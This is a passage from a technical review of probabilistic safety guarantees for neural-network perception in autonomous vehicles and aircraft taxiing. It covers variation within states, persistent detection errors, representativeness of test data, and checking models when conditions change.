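A larger test narrows the range around a measured error rate, but the rate is still an average over many different images that the model treats as one state. During a run, the system may mostly encounter the images in that state where errors are most common. A cause such as glare can also produce errors in several consecutive readings. In both cases, the computed probability of failure can be wrong even if every error rate in the model is correct.

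### Variation inside a state

At a heading of −11 degrees, near the edge of TaxiNet's "straight" class, an error of less than one degree to the left can be enough to produce a wrong answer, whereas at 0 degrees it takes an error of more than 11 degrees. An aircraft that holds a heading of −11 degrees for several seconds will therefore probably get wrong answers more often than the class average of 32.5%. A confidence interval describes only the uncertainty about that average, so it doesn't solve this problem.

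Cleaveland and colleagues tackle the problem in a study of emergency braking. A car approaches a stationary obstacle and has to stay more than 5 metres away from it. At each time step, a detector reports whether it sees the obstacle. If it does, the controller uses the distance d and the speed v to calculate two numbers:

- the time to collision, d / v
- a warning index, (d − d_br) / 2v, where d_br is the distance the car needs to stop and 2 seconds is a human driver's average reaction time

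The car brakes lightly if one of these numbers is at or below its threshold, and fully if both are. The controller has no memory, so when the detector misses the obstacle, the car doesn't brake, even if the detector detected it a moment earlier.

Cleaveland and colleagues build the perception abstraction in three steps:

1. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. For each bin, they compute a Clopper-Pearson interval from L to U for the probability of detection.
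3. They fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the whole dataset. They then widen each interval to run from L − δ to U + δ, where δ is the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values in that bin.

The third step works because the detection probability at any point in a bin can't differ from the bin's average by more than the total variation within the bin. If the interval contains the average and δ is at least as large as the true variation, the widened interval contains the detection probability at every point in the bin.

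Their synthetic detector shows how much this matters. It detects the obstacle at a distance of x metres with probability

1 / (1 + exp(0.1(x − 35)))

This gives a chance of detection of 0.38 at 40 metres, 0.50 at 35 metres and 0.62 at 30 metres. If one bin covers all these distances, a model that uses the bin's average of 0.50 overstates the chance of an early detection, when the car has the most room to brake.

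Bin size has two opposite effects. The table shows an invented test with 100 readings per metre. The bins are centred on 35 metres, and the detector finds the obstacle in half of the readings in each bin.

| Bin width | Readings in the bin | 95% interval for the average | Change in the curve (δ) | Final range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1,000 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.245 | 0.22 to 0.78 |
| 1 m | 100 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.025 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
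| 0.1 m | 10 | 0.19 to 0.81 | 0.0025 | 0.18 to 0.82 |

Narrower bins need less enlargement, but very narrow ones contain too little data, so an intermediate width is best. Narrower bins also make the model larger and slower to check.

### What the theorem promises

The engineer divides an overall risk of error α among the bins, so that all their intervals hold together with probability at least 1 − α. The theorem states that the true probability of avoiding a collision lies between the lowest and highest values that the model checker finds. Its printed statement leaves out the confidence level, but the proof shows that it is 1 − α. (The last line of the proof adds up the confidence levels of the bins instead of their risks of error, though the main text has the correct version.)

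The theorem assumes that δ is at least as large as the true variation in each bin. A logistic curve is smooth, so it can miss a sudden change. Suppose the true detection probability drops from 0.9 to 0.5 in the middle of a bin where the fitted curve falls by only 0.1. The average is 0.7, and widening an interval of 0.68 to 0.72 by 0.1 on each side gives 0.58 to 0.82, which contains neither true value. Cleaveland and colleagues report that the assumption largely held in their case studies, and they leave investigating it theoretically to future work.

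They compared their method with simpler ones on the synthetic detector and on YOLO11, a neural network for object detection, in the driving simulator CARLA. For YOLO11, they collected 181,000 readings from 500 drives towards a red Toyota Prius at a constant 6 metres per second. They then ran the braking system 500 times from a distance of 50 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, so the probability of avoiding a collision was about 0.34, with a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.38. (Without braking, a car at this speed reaches the 5-metre limit in 2.25 seconds.)

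The table shows when each method's range contained the probability of safety observed in the runs.

| Method | Synthetic detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals with enlargement | At every bin width | At every bin width |
| Intervals without enlargement | Only with very small bins | Only with small bins |
| Measured averages alone | Similar to intervals without enlargement, with narrower ranges | Never |
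| The fitted curve's own confidence intervals | Almost the same result as with the true detection probabilities | Not with small bins |

The method that uses only averages follows earlier work by Badithela and colleagues on confusion matrices for different distances. It failed in CARLA at every bin width, which is good evidence that an average can be misleading even when it is based on 181,000 readings.

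The fitted curve did well on the synthetic detector because that detector follows a logistic curve exactly. Its failure on YOLO11 suggests that YOLO11's detection probability has a different shape. The full method relies on the same curve, but only for the amount of variation within each bin, which is a weaker requirement. Its ranges are also quite wide when the bins are large. On the synthetic detector, enlarging the ranges by only 70% of the full amount was enough to contain the observed probability, but the theorem does not cover this smaller enlargement.

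### When one error makes the next more likely

The proof assumes that each reading is drawn independently, with a probability that depends only on the car's current state. The synthetic detector generates its readings this way. A camera, however, may make errors in several consecutive readings, because low sun can last for seconds or a lorry can hide a pedestrian until the car has almost reached the crossing. The CARLA runs don't settle whether YOLO11's errors are independent, because a range that is wide for other reasons can also be wide enough to cover the effect of dependence.

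Suppose a detector misses 10% of the time and an accident requires five misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability that the detector misses on all of the next five readings is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If whatever causes a miss lasts through all five readings, the probability is 1 in 10. For cases in between, let r be the probability that the detector misses again after a miss. The probability of five misses is then 0.1 × r⁴, and the average run of misses lasts 1 / (1 − r) readings.

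| Probability that a miss follows a miss (r) | Average run of misses | Probability that the next five readings all miss | Runs of five or more misses per 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 1.1 | 0.001% | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.6% | 3.1 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4.1% | 8.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6% | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.6% | 1.0 |

All five detectors have the same miss rate, so a confusion matrix does not distinguish between them. The last column peaks at r = 0.8 because, with a fixed miss rate, longer runs of misses must start less often. On a long journey, the most dangerous causes of misses are those that last about as long as an accident takes to happen.

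Dependence between images also weakens safety measures that rely on taking another reading. TaxiNet's guard rejects 17.9% of images, and the published model aborts after ten rejections in a row. If images are independent, the probability of ten rejections is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. If the cause of the first rejection persists through the next nine images, the probability could be as high as 17.9%. Păsăreanu and colleagues take the very small probability of aborting as a sign that the fail-safe mechanism works well. But they also suggest that repeated rejections could indicate a serious sensor failure or bad weather, both of which tend to persist.

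A wrong reading that passes the guard and then repeats is more dangerous than an abort. Without the guard, the probability that both misreadings on the main route to a heading failure occur is 3.3% if they are independent, before accounting for the position estimate. If the conditions that cause the second error always cause the first one too, and last for both readings, the probability is 10.7%.

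### Evidence from driving

Object trackers, which link detections from successive frames, often assume that misses are independent. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that this is unrealistic because detections at nearby time steps are highly correlated. In an example from KITTI, a public driving dataset, a laser-based detector detects a car for some time, misses it for three time steps and then detects it again. They attribute the gap to the car's distance and its black surface, which absorbs the laser light. Both causes are likely to persist from one scan to the next.

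When a detector misses a car three times in a row, the tracker has to estimate whether the car is still there. If the detector misses 5% of the time and its misses are independent, three in a row have a probability of 0.000125, and the tracker gives the car an 11% chance of still being there. Motro and Ghosh instead add a hidden yes-or-no variable, "detectable", which tends to keep its value from one step to the next. If the influence of its earlier value halves at each step, three misses in a row have a probability of about 0.007, 55 times as high, and the car has an 87.5% chance of still being there. That rate is assumed rather than measured. But adding persistence improved tracking with all three detectors they tested on KITTI, which would be hard to explain if the errors were independent.

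A tracker can keep short gaps from reaching the controller, so the length of a gap matters even more. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a safety case for a car that approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker loses the vehicle after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more lead to a crash. At a miss rate of 10%, the probability of 14 misses in a row is 1 in 100 trillion if misses are independent, but 2.5% if r = 0.9. The safety claim therefore depends almost entirely on how long misses last.

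Gaps can also be harmful after they end. In simulations with injected errors, *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found that the car collided in 27.3% of highway runs when the vehicle ahead disappeared for more than 0.4 seconds, which is four misses in a row at ten readings per second. The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average.

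Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, separately varied the detection rate and the length of the gaps in detection. They used a two-state Markov chain to decide when Apollo, an open-source driving program, could see the vehicle it was following in a simulator. Raising the detection rate reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if every gap was short.

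But short gaps can be dangerous when they are frequent. In another of their tests, a pedestrian crossed the road, and the detector saw the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes lost the link to the previous frame. As the chance of losing the link approached one half, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it failed to predict the crossing and didn't brake. An engineer can't tell whether a pattern of errors is safe without knowing how the controller responds to it.

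### Error models with memory

These experiments used invented error patterns. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted a similar model to data. A perception error model (PEM) takes the true objects around a car and returns the objects that its perception system would report. They ran Apollo's perception software on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes, each 20 seconds long. For each zone around the car and each of four levels of visibility, they counted how often an object went from detected to missed and back. If w_kl is the number of times that state k led to state l, the estimate is

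P(next state is l | current state is k) = w_kl / (w_k0 + w_k1)

where 0 means missed and 1 means detected. The formula is the same as for a confusion matrix, but it counts pairs of successive frames instead of single ones. Separate matrices for zones and visibility also reduce the variation inside each state. Many zones contain little data, so the fitting method pulls their values towards those of neighbouring zones.

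nuScenes has labels only twice per second, so the counts miss any gap that begins and ends between two labels. The probabilities also apply only to steps of half a second. If r = 0.8 at two readings per second, gaps last 2.5 seconds on average, but a simulation that used the same value at ten readings per second would make them last only 0.5 seconds. The model also draws position errors independently at each step. A real detector might place a pedestrian a metre too far to the left for several seconds, and a tracker could not remove that error by averaging.

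In the simulations, Apollo with only a camera came within one metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of 500 runs, and never did so with a laser scanner. Piazzoni and colleagues attribute this to the camera's large position errors, since the two sensors detected the pedestrian about equally often. The result supports testing perception and control together, but it is not evidence about how long missed detections last.

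*Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review, describes other models in which position errors depend on earlier ones. Some predict each error from the one before, while recurrent neural networks reproduce patterns over longer periods. Error models are still often compared with baselines that treat errors as independent. For example, *EMPERROR* (2024) presents a more detailed error model and compares it with a baseline that drops detections at random at the measured miss rate.

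Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, include the memory in the equations for the car's motion. Detection switches on and off according to a continuous-time Markov chain, whose rates are per second and so do not depend on the camera's frame rate. They give a condition under which the average squared deviation from a target, such as the correct gap to the car ahead, stays below a computable limit. This is weaker than a collision probability but can be used to derive one. For example, if the average squared error in the gap is at most 4 square metres, the probability of an error of 10 metres or more at any given moment is at most 4/100, or 4%. The limit does not directly bound the probability that such an error occurs at some point during a journey.

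### Bringing persistence into the safety calculation

The most direct remedy is to add the error history to the state of the Markov chain. A model checker can then analyse the larger chain as usual. For the detector above, the model needs to record only whether the last reading was a miss. TaxiNet would be harder to model this way, because 15 true states and 15 possible previous estimates would require a table of 225 rows, and the 11,108 images would provide about 49 for each row.

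A hidden variable like "detectable" needs far less data, because it only doubles the number of states. It also suits causes of error that persist across readings, such as low sun throughout a taxiing run. The controller must not have access to this variable, just as it cannot access the true state in DeepDECS. The engineer has to estimate how often the hidden condition begins and how long it lasts, and may overlook a cause.

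Sampling whole runs avoids the need to model persistence. Each run either fails or doesn't, and that result already reflects any dependence between its readings. Only the runs have to be independent. The 500 braking runs in CARLA are a sample of this kind. But n in the 3/n rule is then the number of complete runs, so a claim about rare failures may need tens of thousands of them. A new controller also needs a new set of runs. Replaying recorded video to it doesn't help much, because its steering would have produced different images.

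Simulation can reduce the effort of testing whole runs. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) combines a perception error model with adaptive splitting, which finds rare failures sooner by copying the runs closest to a violation and continuing them. However, if the model's errors don't depend on earlier ones, simulating whole runs repeats the mistake in the Markov chain.

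Worst-case analysis does not require an estimate of how long errors persist. Interval models let the probability of an error change from step to step, but only within a given range, so a range of 9% to 11% for the miss rate does not cover a detector that misses 90% of the time after a miss. The engineer could widen the range to include the worst hidden condition, as Cleaveland and colleagues do for the worst distance. But if the detector detects nothing in glare, the range extends to 100%, and the worst case in model checking becomes glare on every journey. Modelling glare as a hidden variable would let the analysis account for how rare it is.

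Worst-case analysis is more useful for finding out what the controller can tolerate. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) cites work by Philipp and colleagues that verifies how much perception error a vehicle can withstand in a simple scenario without a collision. The perception errors in *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) include a bounded bias, which can stay at its limit for as long as its cause lasts. The engineer has to show separately that real errors stay within the limit.

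Where labelled video exists, the best choice is probably to add a hidden variable or a short history to the model, because the extended model can still be used to compare controllers. A smaller number of complete runs with the chosen controller can then reveal large mistakes in the model.

### How many samples a video contains

Persistence also affects the confidence intervals, because nearly identical frames count for fewer independent samples. For a two-state chain, let λ be the probability of a miss after a miss minus the probability of a miss after a detection. For a long recording, n frames then determine the miss rate about as precisely as

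n × (1 − λ) / (1 + λ)

independent images. With a miss rate of 10% and r = 0.9, a miss follows a detection with probability 0.011, so λ = 0.889 and 17,000 frames are worth about 1,000 independent images. An analyst who counted every frame as independent would get an interval about a quarter of the proper width. It would claim 95% confidence but contain the true rate only about 37% of the time.

The same problem affects the 181,000 readings from CARLA. Each of the 500 drives produced about 362 readings, or one every 0.6 metres. A bin 5 metres wide contains about 4,300 readings, with eight or nine successive ones from each drive. If the detection rate in the bin is 50%, 4,300 independent readings give a 95% interval of ±1.5 percentage points. If each drive's readings in the bin all agree with each other, there are effectively 500 samples and the interval is ±4.4 points. The theorem's confidence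 level requires independent readings, so it may be too high for these data.

A higher frame rate would add readings without solving this. A simple solution is to use one randomly chosen frame per drive for each bin. Another is to keep all the frames but calculate the interval by resampling complete drives, which preserves the dependence within each one. Both methods need many separate drives in varied conditions. The full sequences are still needed to measure how long errors last, because unrelated single images can't show this.

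## What makes test data representative, and what happens when conditions change?

If glare causes errors and the test images contain less of it than occurs in operation, the measured error rates will be too low, however many images the engineer collects. Confidence intervals account for chance variation in the sample, but they assume that the sample comes from the same distribution as the images in operation. The engineer needs separate reasons to believe this assumption, and a plan for when it stops being true.

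### What has to match

The mix of true classes in the test data need not match the mix in operation, because DeepDECS calculates error rates separately for each true class. Calinescu and colleagues take the 25% share of collision courses in the robot's model from records of earlier journeys, so those records, rather than the test dataset, must accurately reflect the mix in operation.

Within each true state, however, the test inputs have to follow the same distribution as the inputs in operation. Let s be the true state, y the network's answer, and e the conditions that affect the image, such as light, weather, sensor faults and the appearance of objects. Then

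p(y | s) = Σ_e p(e | s) · p(y | s, e)

The factor p(y | s, e) describes how well the camera and network perform under given conditions, and p(e | s) is how often those conditions occur. A test dataset with the wrong mix of conditions therefore gives the wrong error rate, even if it contains every condition.

TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25% on bright images and 53.87% on dark ones. The counts below come from the confusion matrices of Watson and colleagues. They cover cases where the aircraft was in the centre and pointing straight, and where the network got the position right.

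| Lighting | Heading reported as straight | Heading reported as left | Heading reported as right | Share reported as left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 964 | 44 | 30 | 4% |
| Dark | 499 | 621 | 14 | 55% |

Pooling the two rows gives the 31% used earlier for this error, which is far too high for bright images and far too low for dark ones. It is correct only if about 52% of such images are dark, as in this dataset. If 10% were dark, the rate would be 9%. The error most likely to turn the aircraft too far, a rightward heading reported as leftward, is also more common in dark images. When the aircraft was in the centre and its position was reported correctly, this error occurred in 1 of 262 bright images and 23 of 295 dark ones.

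The controller can also change the inputs within a state. In the simulations that supplied the robot's data, the other agent starts at a random place up to 10 units to either side and up to 10 units ahead, with a random heading. But when the robot waits and looks again, the agent has moved, so second looks may involve different distances and angles. A more cautious controller takes more second looks, so test data that represent one controller's encounters may not represent another's, even in the same warehouse.

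### How test data go wrong

An engineer can generate as many inputs as they want with a simulator, but its settings determine which inputs are common. The robot's simulator gives the other agent a speed from 0 to 2 units per second and a turning rate of up to 45 degrees per second, with all values equally likely. Forklifts that follow straight aisles would produce quite different encounters. The network's miss rate in those encounters could be higher or lower than in simulation, and the engineer can't tell which from the simulated rate.

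An engineer who can limit how much operation differs from the test data can also bound the error rate. If no input of a given class is more than c times as likely in operation as in the test data, an error rate of p in the test can rise to at most c × p in operation. The robot's rate of dangerous errors that pass the confidence check is 3.2%. With c = 3, it could reach 9.6%, which would reduce the probability of passing a waypoint safely from 0.988 to 0.966 if harmless encounters stay the same. The robot could then pass three waypoints instead of nine before its chance of avoiding a collision fell below 0.9.

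No such c exists for kinds of input that the test data lack. If a share w of the inputs in operation is of an untested kind, the error rate could be as high as (1 − w)p + w, so each percentage point of untested inputs can add about one percentage point to the error rate. To claim that an error happens less than once in 10,000 readings, an engineer therefore has to argue that fewer than one input in 10,000 is of an untested kind, or that the network also handles those inputs well.

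The F1Tenth car's data have a gap of this sort. Watson and colleagues simulated each laser scan from a point near the centre of a grid position. This suits their model, which moves the car from one grid position to the next. But a real car would spend much of its time between those centres, where the network's error rates may differ.

Real data can be just as unrepresentative. Photographers may prefer dry days, or may discard blurred pictures that the camera would pass to the network in operation. Deliberate bias is less of a problem, because an engineer who photographs extra dark scenes can calculate the error rate for each lighting condition and weight the rates by how often each condition occurs in operation.

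Leakage is a different fault, in which test inputs closely resemble inputs used in training. Suppose 40% of test frames have a near-duplicate in the training data, and the network errs on 1% of these and 10% of the rest. The measured error rate is 6.4%, but the rate on new journeys would be 10%. Assigning each drive entirely to either the training data or the test data prevents this.

Leakage can also occur when data from the same person appears in both the training and test sets. Calinescu and colleagues didn't state whether they kept each driver's readings together when they split the driver data. The network's inputs include the driver's gender and measures of stress and workload, which could help it recognise drivers from the training data. If some drivers appear in both sets, the measured rates describe those drivers better than new ones.

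### Arguing that the data cover the domain

An engineer usually starts by listing the conditions in the operational design domain and checking that the dataset contains each one. The number of combinations grows quickly. Three kinds of light, three of weather, three of road surface and two camera lens conditions give 54 combinations, and combining these with TaxiNet's 15 states gives 810 cells. Ruling out an error rate above 1% in every cell takes about 300 error-free images per cell, or 243,000 in total. A limit of 0.1% takes about 2.4 million.

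The engineer doesn't need a separate table for conditions that make no difference to the network, but identifying them requires data from every condition on the list. Conditions may also interact. A wet surface, for example, might be harmless under cloud but blinding in low sun. The list also leaves out any condition that nobody thought of.

Another approach compares the test data directly with unlabelled images from operation. The engineer trains a second classifier to tell the two apart, using equal numbers of each. If the best possible classifier had accuracy A, no error rate could differ between the two sources by more than 2A − 1. With A = 0.52, the largest possible difference is 4 percentage points.

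This comparison is much better at finding a mismatch than at ruling one out. A trained classifier may be worse than the best possible one, so a score near 50% doesn't prove that the sources are alike. Even proof that the difference is at most 4 points would be too coarse for the robot, whose rate of dangerous errors is only 3.2%. A high score can also be a false alarm, for instance if a new camera adds a date to each picture. The comparison has to be made separately for each true state, because otherwise a harmless change in the mix of states would look like a change in the images.

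Neither approach measures the error rates that the safety calculation uses. With labelled data from the new environment, an engineer can compare these rates directly, as Peper and colleagues do in a method described below.

### A table and a result for each condition

When engineers know that a condition changes the error rates, they can keep the data from that condition separate. Watson and colleagues define a scenario as a condition e and a number of control steps H, such as 20 steps in the dark. Each condition has its own confusion matrix, which gives a Markov chain with transition matrix P_e.

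The method summarises a scenario by two parts of the matrix P_e raised to the power H. The vector b contains the probability of failure during the scenario from each starting state. The matrix A contains the probabilities of ending in each working state without having failed. If the system goes through one scenario and then another, the combined failure probabilities are

b₁ + A₁b₂

The system can fail in the first scenario, or it can survive the first and fail in the second, starting from the state the first left it in. The combined matrix of surviving runs is A₁A₂, so the same step can add further scenarios.

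If x lists the probabilities of the starting states, the failure probability is x · b. Optimisation software can find the permitted x that gives the highest failure probability. An engineer can also work out which starting conditions keep x · b below a chosen limit.

These are the worst-case failure probabilities for TaxiNet over two scenarios of 20 steps each. In the "Centred and straight" column, the aircraft starts centred and straight with probability at least 0.9. The other two columns use the same threshold.

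| Lighting | Centred and straight | Near the centre | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| All images pooled | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

For an aircraft that starts well, the pooled result is ten times the correct value for a bright run and a little over half the correct value for a dark one. It is more accurate as an average over many runs. The heading accuracies imply that about 43% of the images are bright. If 43% of runs were entirely bright and the rest entirely dark, the average failure probability would be at most 0.33, close to the pooled 0.307. But an airport where 90% of runs take place in bright light would have an average of at most 0.08, which the engineer can calculate from the separate results but not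 from the pooled one.

The order of the conditions also affects the failure probability. For an aircraft that starts near the centre, the probability is 0.570 if darkness comes first and 0.371 if it comes second. A bright first half probably gives the controller time to correct a poor start, whereas after a dark first half the aircraft may already be too far off course for good readings to help.

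The F1Tenth results show the same effect more clearly. The conditions here are types of track segment, and the car starts in the middle, facing straight ahead, with probability at least 0.9.

| Track segments | Worst-case failure probability |
|---|---|
| Four left turns | 0.338 |
| Four right turns | 0.069 |
| Right, straight, straight, right | 0.060 |
| Right, straight, straight, left | 0.514 |

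One left turn after a right turn and two straights is more dangerous than four left turns in a row, probably because the car reaches the left turn in a bad position or at a bad angle. Multiplying a separate success rate for each segment would miss this effect, which the matrix A captures by carrying the car's position from one segment to the next.

Generating the summaries took about 80 seconds for TaxiNet and six minutes for F1Tenth. After that, combining them for a new sequence takes very little time.

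### When nobody knows the order of conditions

An engineer often can't predict when the light will change. Watson and colleagues provide rules that bound the failure probability for any order. They first look for a condition φ on the starting probabilities that meets two requirements for every scenario:

- from any start that satisfies φ, the scenario fails with probability at most ε;
- if it doesn't fail, the probabilities of the states at the end satisfy φ again.

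The system can then enter the next scenario with the same limit on its risk. After k scenarios in any order, its failure probability is at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k

For bright scenarios alone, Watson and colleagues use ε = 0.01, which limits the probability of failure to 9.6% over ten scenarios (200 control steps). For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, they use ε = 0.306, and the limit is 52% after two scenarios and 84% after five.

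The rules give safe limits, but these can be very loose. For any track made of right turns and straights, the limit on the car's probability of failure is ε = 0.13 per segment, or 43% over four segments. The direct calculations above gave 6% and 7% for two such tracks, although they used a different set of starting conditions. On straights alone, ε is zero, so the model car never fails, however long the track is.

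The paper's worked example of these rules contains a mistake. It uses the system with two working states described earlier, which fails with probability 0.2 from state 1 and 0.1 from state 2. The condition φ allows each state a probability of up to 0.7, and Watson and colleagues report that a solver confirmed ε = 0.15. But a system that starts in state 1 with probability 0.7 fails with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. With ε = 0.15, the rule limits the probability of failure over two runs to 0.278, while the true probability from this start is 0.301. The rule is sound, and ε = 0.17 gives a correct limit of 0.311.

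Watson and colleagues warn that the failure probabilities come from highly simplified models and need to be "taken with a grain of salt". The method also requires a finite list of conditions, with fixed error rates for each state under each condition. Dusk, for example, is neither bright nor dark, and its error rates may fall outside the range between the two. Low sun may count as bright but cause more errors than darkness. Watson and colleagues leave gradual changes in conditions to future work.

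### Testing a model in a new environment

Peper and colleagues use a three-step method to check whether a model built in one environment still applies in another. They define an environment as a probability distribution over everything that affects a sensor reading except the system's own state.

1. Build an interval Markov model in the original environment, with confidence intervals for the estimates in each tile of the state space. For each combination of tile and estimate, a program works out which tiles the system could reach next.
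2. Bound the probability of failure. The model checker finds the worst case over the intervals and the possible next tiles. The paper writes the resulting lowest probability of success as 1 − β.
3. Validate the model in the new environment. The engineer collects labelled readings there and computes the probability, 1 − γ, that the new system's error rates lie inside the old intervals.

The first step could miss some of the next tiles because the program tries only the corners of each tile. That is enough if the system responds steadily across the tile, but a neural controller might choose a different action in the middle than at every corner. Peper and colleagues checked that their models covered all the trajectories they simulated, which supports the models but doesn't prove that they cover every possible trajectory.

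The third step takes the Dirichlet distribution with the uniform prior described earlier and updates it for each tile with the counts from the new environment. A program then draws many random sets of error rates from each tile's updated distribution. The tile's value of 1 − γ is the share of draws that fall inside all of its intervals.

Suppose the network made 20 errors in 200 readings in the original environment. The 95% confidence interval for its error rate in that environment then runs from 6.2% to 15.0%.

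| Readings in the new environment | Measured error rate | Probability that the true rate is inside the old interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 errors in 100 | 10% | 86% |
| 100 errors in 1,000 | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 20 errors in 100 | 20% | 7% |

The result falls sharply when the error rate doubles. But it also depends on the amount of new data, so a middling value may mean that the environment has changed or only that the test was small. A low value doesn't necessarily mean danger, because the error rate would also fall outside the interval if the network made hardly any errors in the new environment.

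### What the nested guarantee claims

The combined claim for the new environment is that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the new system succeeds on at least a fraction 1 − β of its runs. The bound β on the failure rate holds for every system inside the interval model, so the only remaining uncertainty is whether the new system is inside it.

The confidence level 1 − α for the original environment is frequentist, like that of any confidence interval, while 1 − γ for the new environment is Bayesian, a degree of belief given one dataset and a prior. The claim about the new environment doesn't need α, because it doesn't matter whether the old intervals were right about the old environment. The claim uses them only as a fixed set of models whose safety the model checker has already bounded.

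As printed, the theorem for the new environment presents 1 − γ as a probability over validation datasets, but the definition makes it a probability over possible systems given the data. The theorem also refers to runs of the original system where it should refer to runs of the new one. Both errors are easy to correct, but the distinction between the two probabilities matters in practice because γ is not the rate at which such claims turn out wrong.

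A more serious problem is how the method combines the tiles. The guarantee requires the new system to be inside the intervals in every tile at once, but Peper and colleagues report the median of the tiles' probabilities, because tiles with little data would otherwise dominate. Their highest median in the original environment is 0.778, so at least half of the tiles have a probability no higher than that. The prior treats the tiles as independent, so their probabilities multiply. Even with 100 tiles, rather than the model's 576, the probability that all are inside would be at most 0.778⁵⁰, or about 4 in a million.

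The paper also offers the lowest value of any tile as a conservative alternative, but even that is too high, because the probability that every tile is inside can't exceed the lowest value and is usually far below it. To reach 95% for all 576 tiles with the union bound, their values would have to average 0.9999. The medians can therefore serve as a score for how similar two environments are, but not as the theorem's 1 − γ.

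### Results for the waypoint and the mountain car

The median worked well as a score in the experiment where an agent crosses a square towards a waypoint. Peper and colleagues changed the environment by adding a constant error to the agent's estimates and collected 1,000 runs in each version.

| Environment | Constant error | Share of successful runs | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, four datasets | 0 | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
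| Changed, ten versions | 2.45 to 3.00 | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0 |

The changed versions are all extreme. The agent succeeds if it comes within 2 units of the waypoint, and every constant error tested was larger than that. Peper and colleagues left out errors between 0 and 2.45 because they couldn't conclusively label those environments as inside or outside the model. Their criterion required the measured success rate to be clearly below the model's range of 0.58 to 1. An environment where success fell from 100% to 70% would not have met it, but an engineer would want to detect that drop.

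They suggest that a threshold of 0.5 would separate the two groups perfectly, and in this table it does. In their tile-size experiment, however, the scores were between 0.31 and 0.46, apparently without any change in the environment, so the same threshold would have rejected all of those models. The printed noise settings are also inconsistent, with a constant variance of 0.5 for the training environment but a range from 0.5 to 4.0 for the matching validation environment.

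A higher confidence level for the original model widens the intervals, which makes the new system more likely to fit inside them but lowers the guaranteed probability of success. In the extreme, intervals from 0 to 1 would fit every environment but guarantee almost nothing.

The second experiment used the mountain car, a standard control problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to reach the top. Peper and colleagues added random noise to the images from which the network estimates the car's position. The track is 1.8 units long. For one image at each noise level, the estimate was off by 0.01 units without noise, 0.25 at the level used for training the model, and 0.58 at five times that level.

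Such noisy images would have been a good test of the method, but the validation used 50 new runs at the original noise level. So the experiment shows how the score and the safety bound vary with the confidence level, but not whether the score detects a change. If the runs lasted at most 200 steps, the limit in the safety requirement, they supplied at most 10,000 readings for 1,008 tiles, or fewer than 10 per tile on average.

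Even with a correct joint probability, an engineer might do better to build a new model than to validate the old one. Validation needs labelled readings from every relevant tile in the new environment, and the same readings would provide new confidence intervals. Building the waypoint model took only about two minutes. A new model bounds the new system's safety directly, without a prior, and can show that the new environment is safer than the old one. Validation is more useful as a quick test of whether an existing result still applies, or when the engineer has good reasons for an informative prior.

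### Detecting changed conditions during operation

Both methods run before the system enters service, but conditions can change afterwards. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer that later has to operate in snow. Their guarantees cover only the operational design domain that the test data represent, and outside it a DeepDECS controller may violate its requirements. They propose, as future work, having the system monitor for such changes so that engineers can repeat the DeepDECS process with new data.

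Some of the methods needed to handle changing conditions exist. Peper and colleagues point to earlier work that checks a model's validity at run time, either by monitoring confidence in the model or by sampling its parameters. A change in the weather would call for the same steps that the 2025 extension of DeepDECS takes after retraining, but somebody first has to notice the change and collect labelled data.

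Monitors work best for conditions that the engineer has already tested. Suppose that 20% of an aircraft's runs are in the dark. With the failure probabilities above for an aircraft that starts well, up to 0.8 × 0.030 + 0.2 × 0.551 = 13.4% of all runs would fail. A light sensor that keeps the aircraft parked on 90% of the dark runs would reduce this to 3.5%. The monitor restores most of the guarantee for bright conditions, but it does so by cancelling runs. If the controller has a separate setting for darkness, the monitor can switch to that setting instead of keeping the aircraft parked.

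The calculation has to include the monitor's mistakes and delays. In the F1Tenth model, the controller always has the correct segment type, but a real car would sometimes misidentify it. If the light fails during a run, the aircraft continues for a few steps before the monitor reacts. The scenario method can account for this delay by adding a short dark scenario after the bright one.

Unfamiliar conditions are harder to recognise because there are no data to recognise them from. Calinescu and colleagues suggest monitoring whether the results of checks on the network get worse over time, which requires no labels. The robot's confidence check should pass about 57% of its readings when another agent is nearby. Detecting a fall to 50% with probability 0.9 and a 1% chance of a false alarm takes roughly 700 independent readings. An alarm based on fewer readings would miss more changes or raise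 more false alarms.

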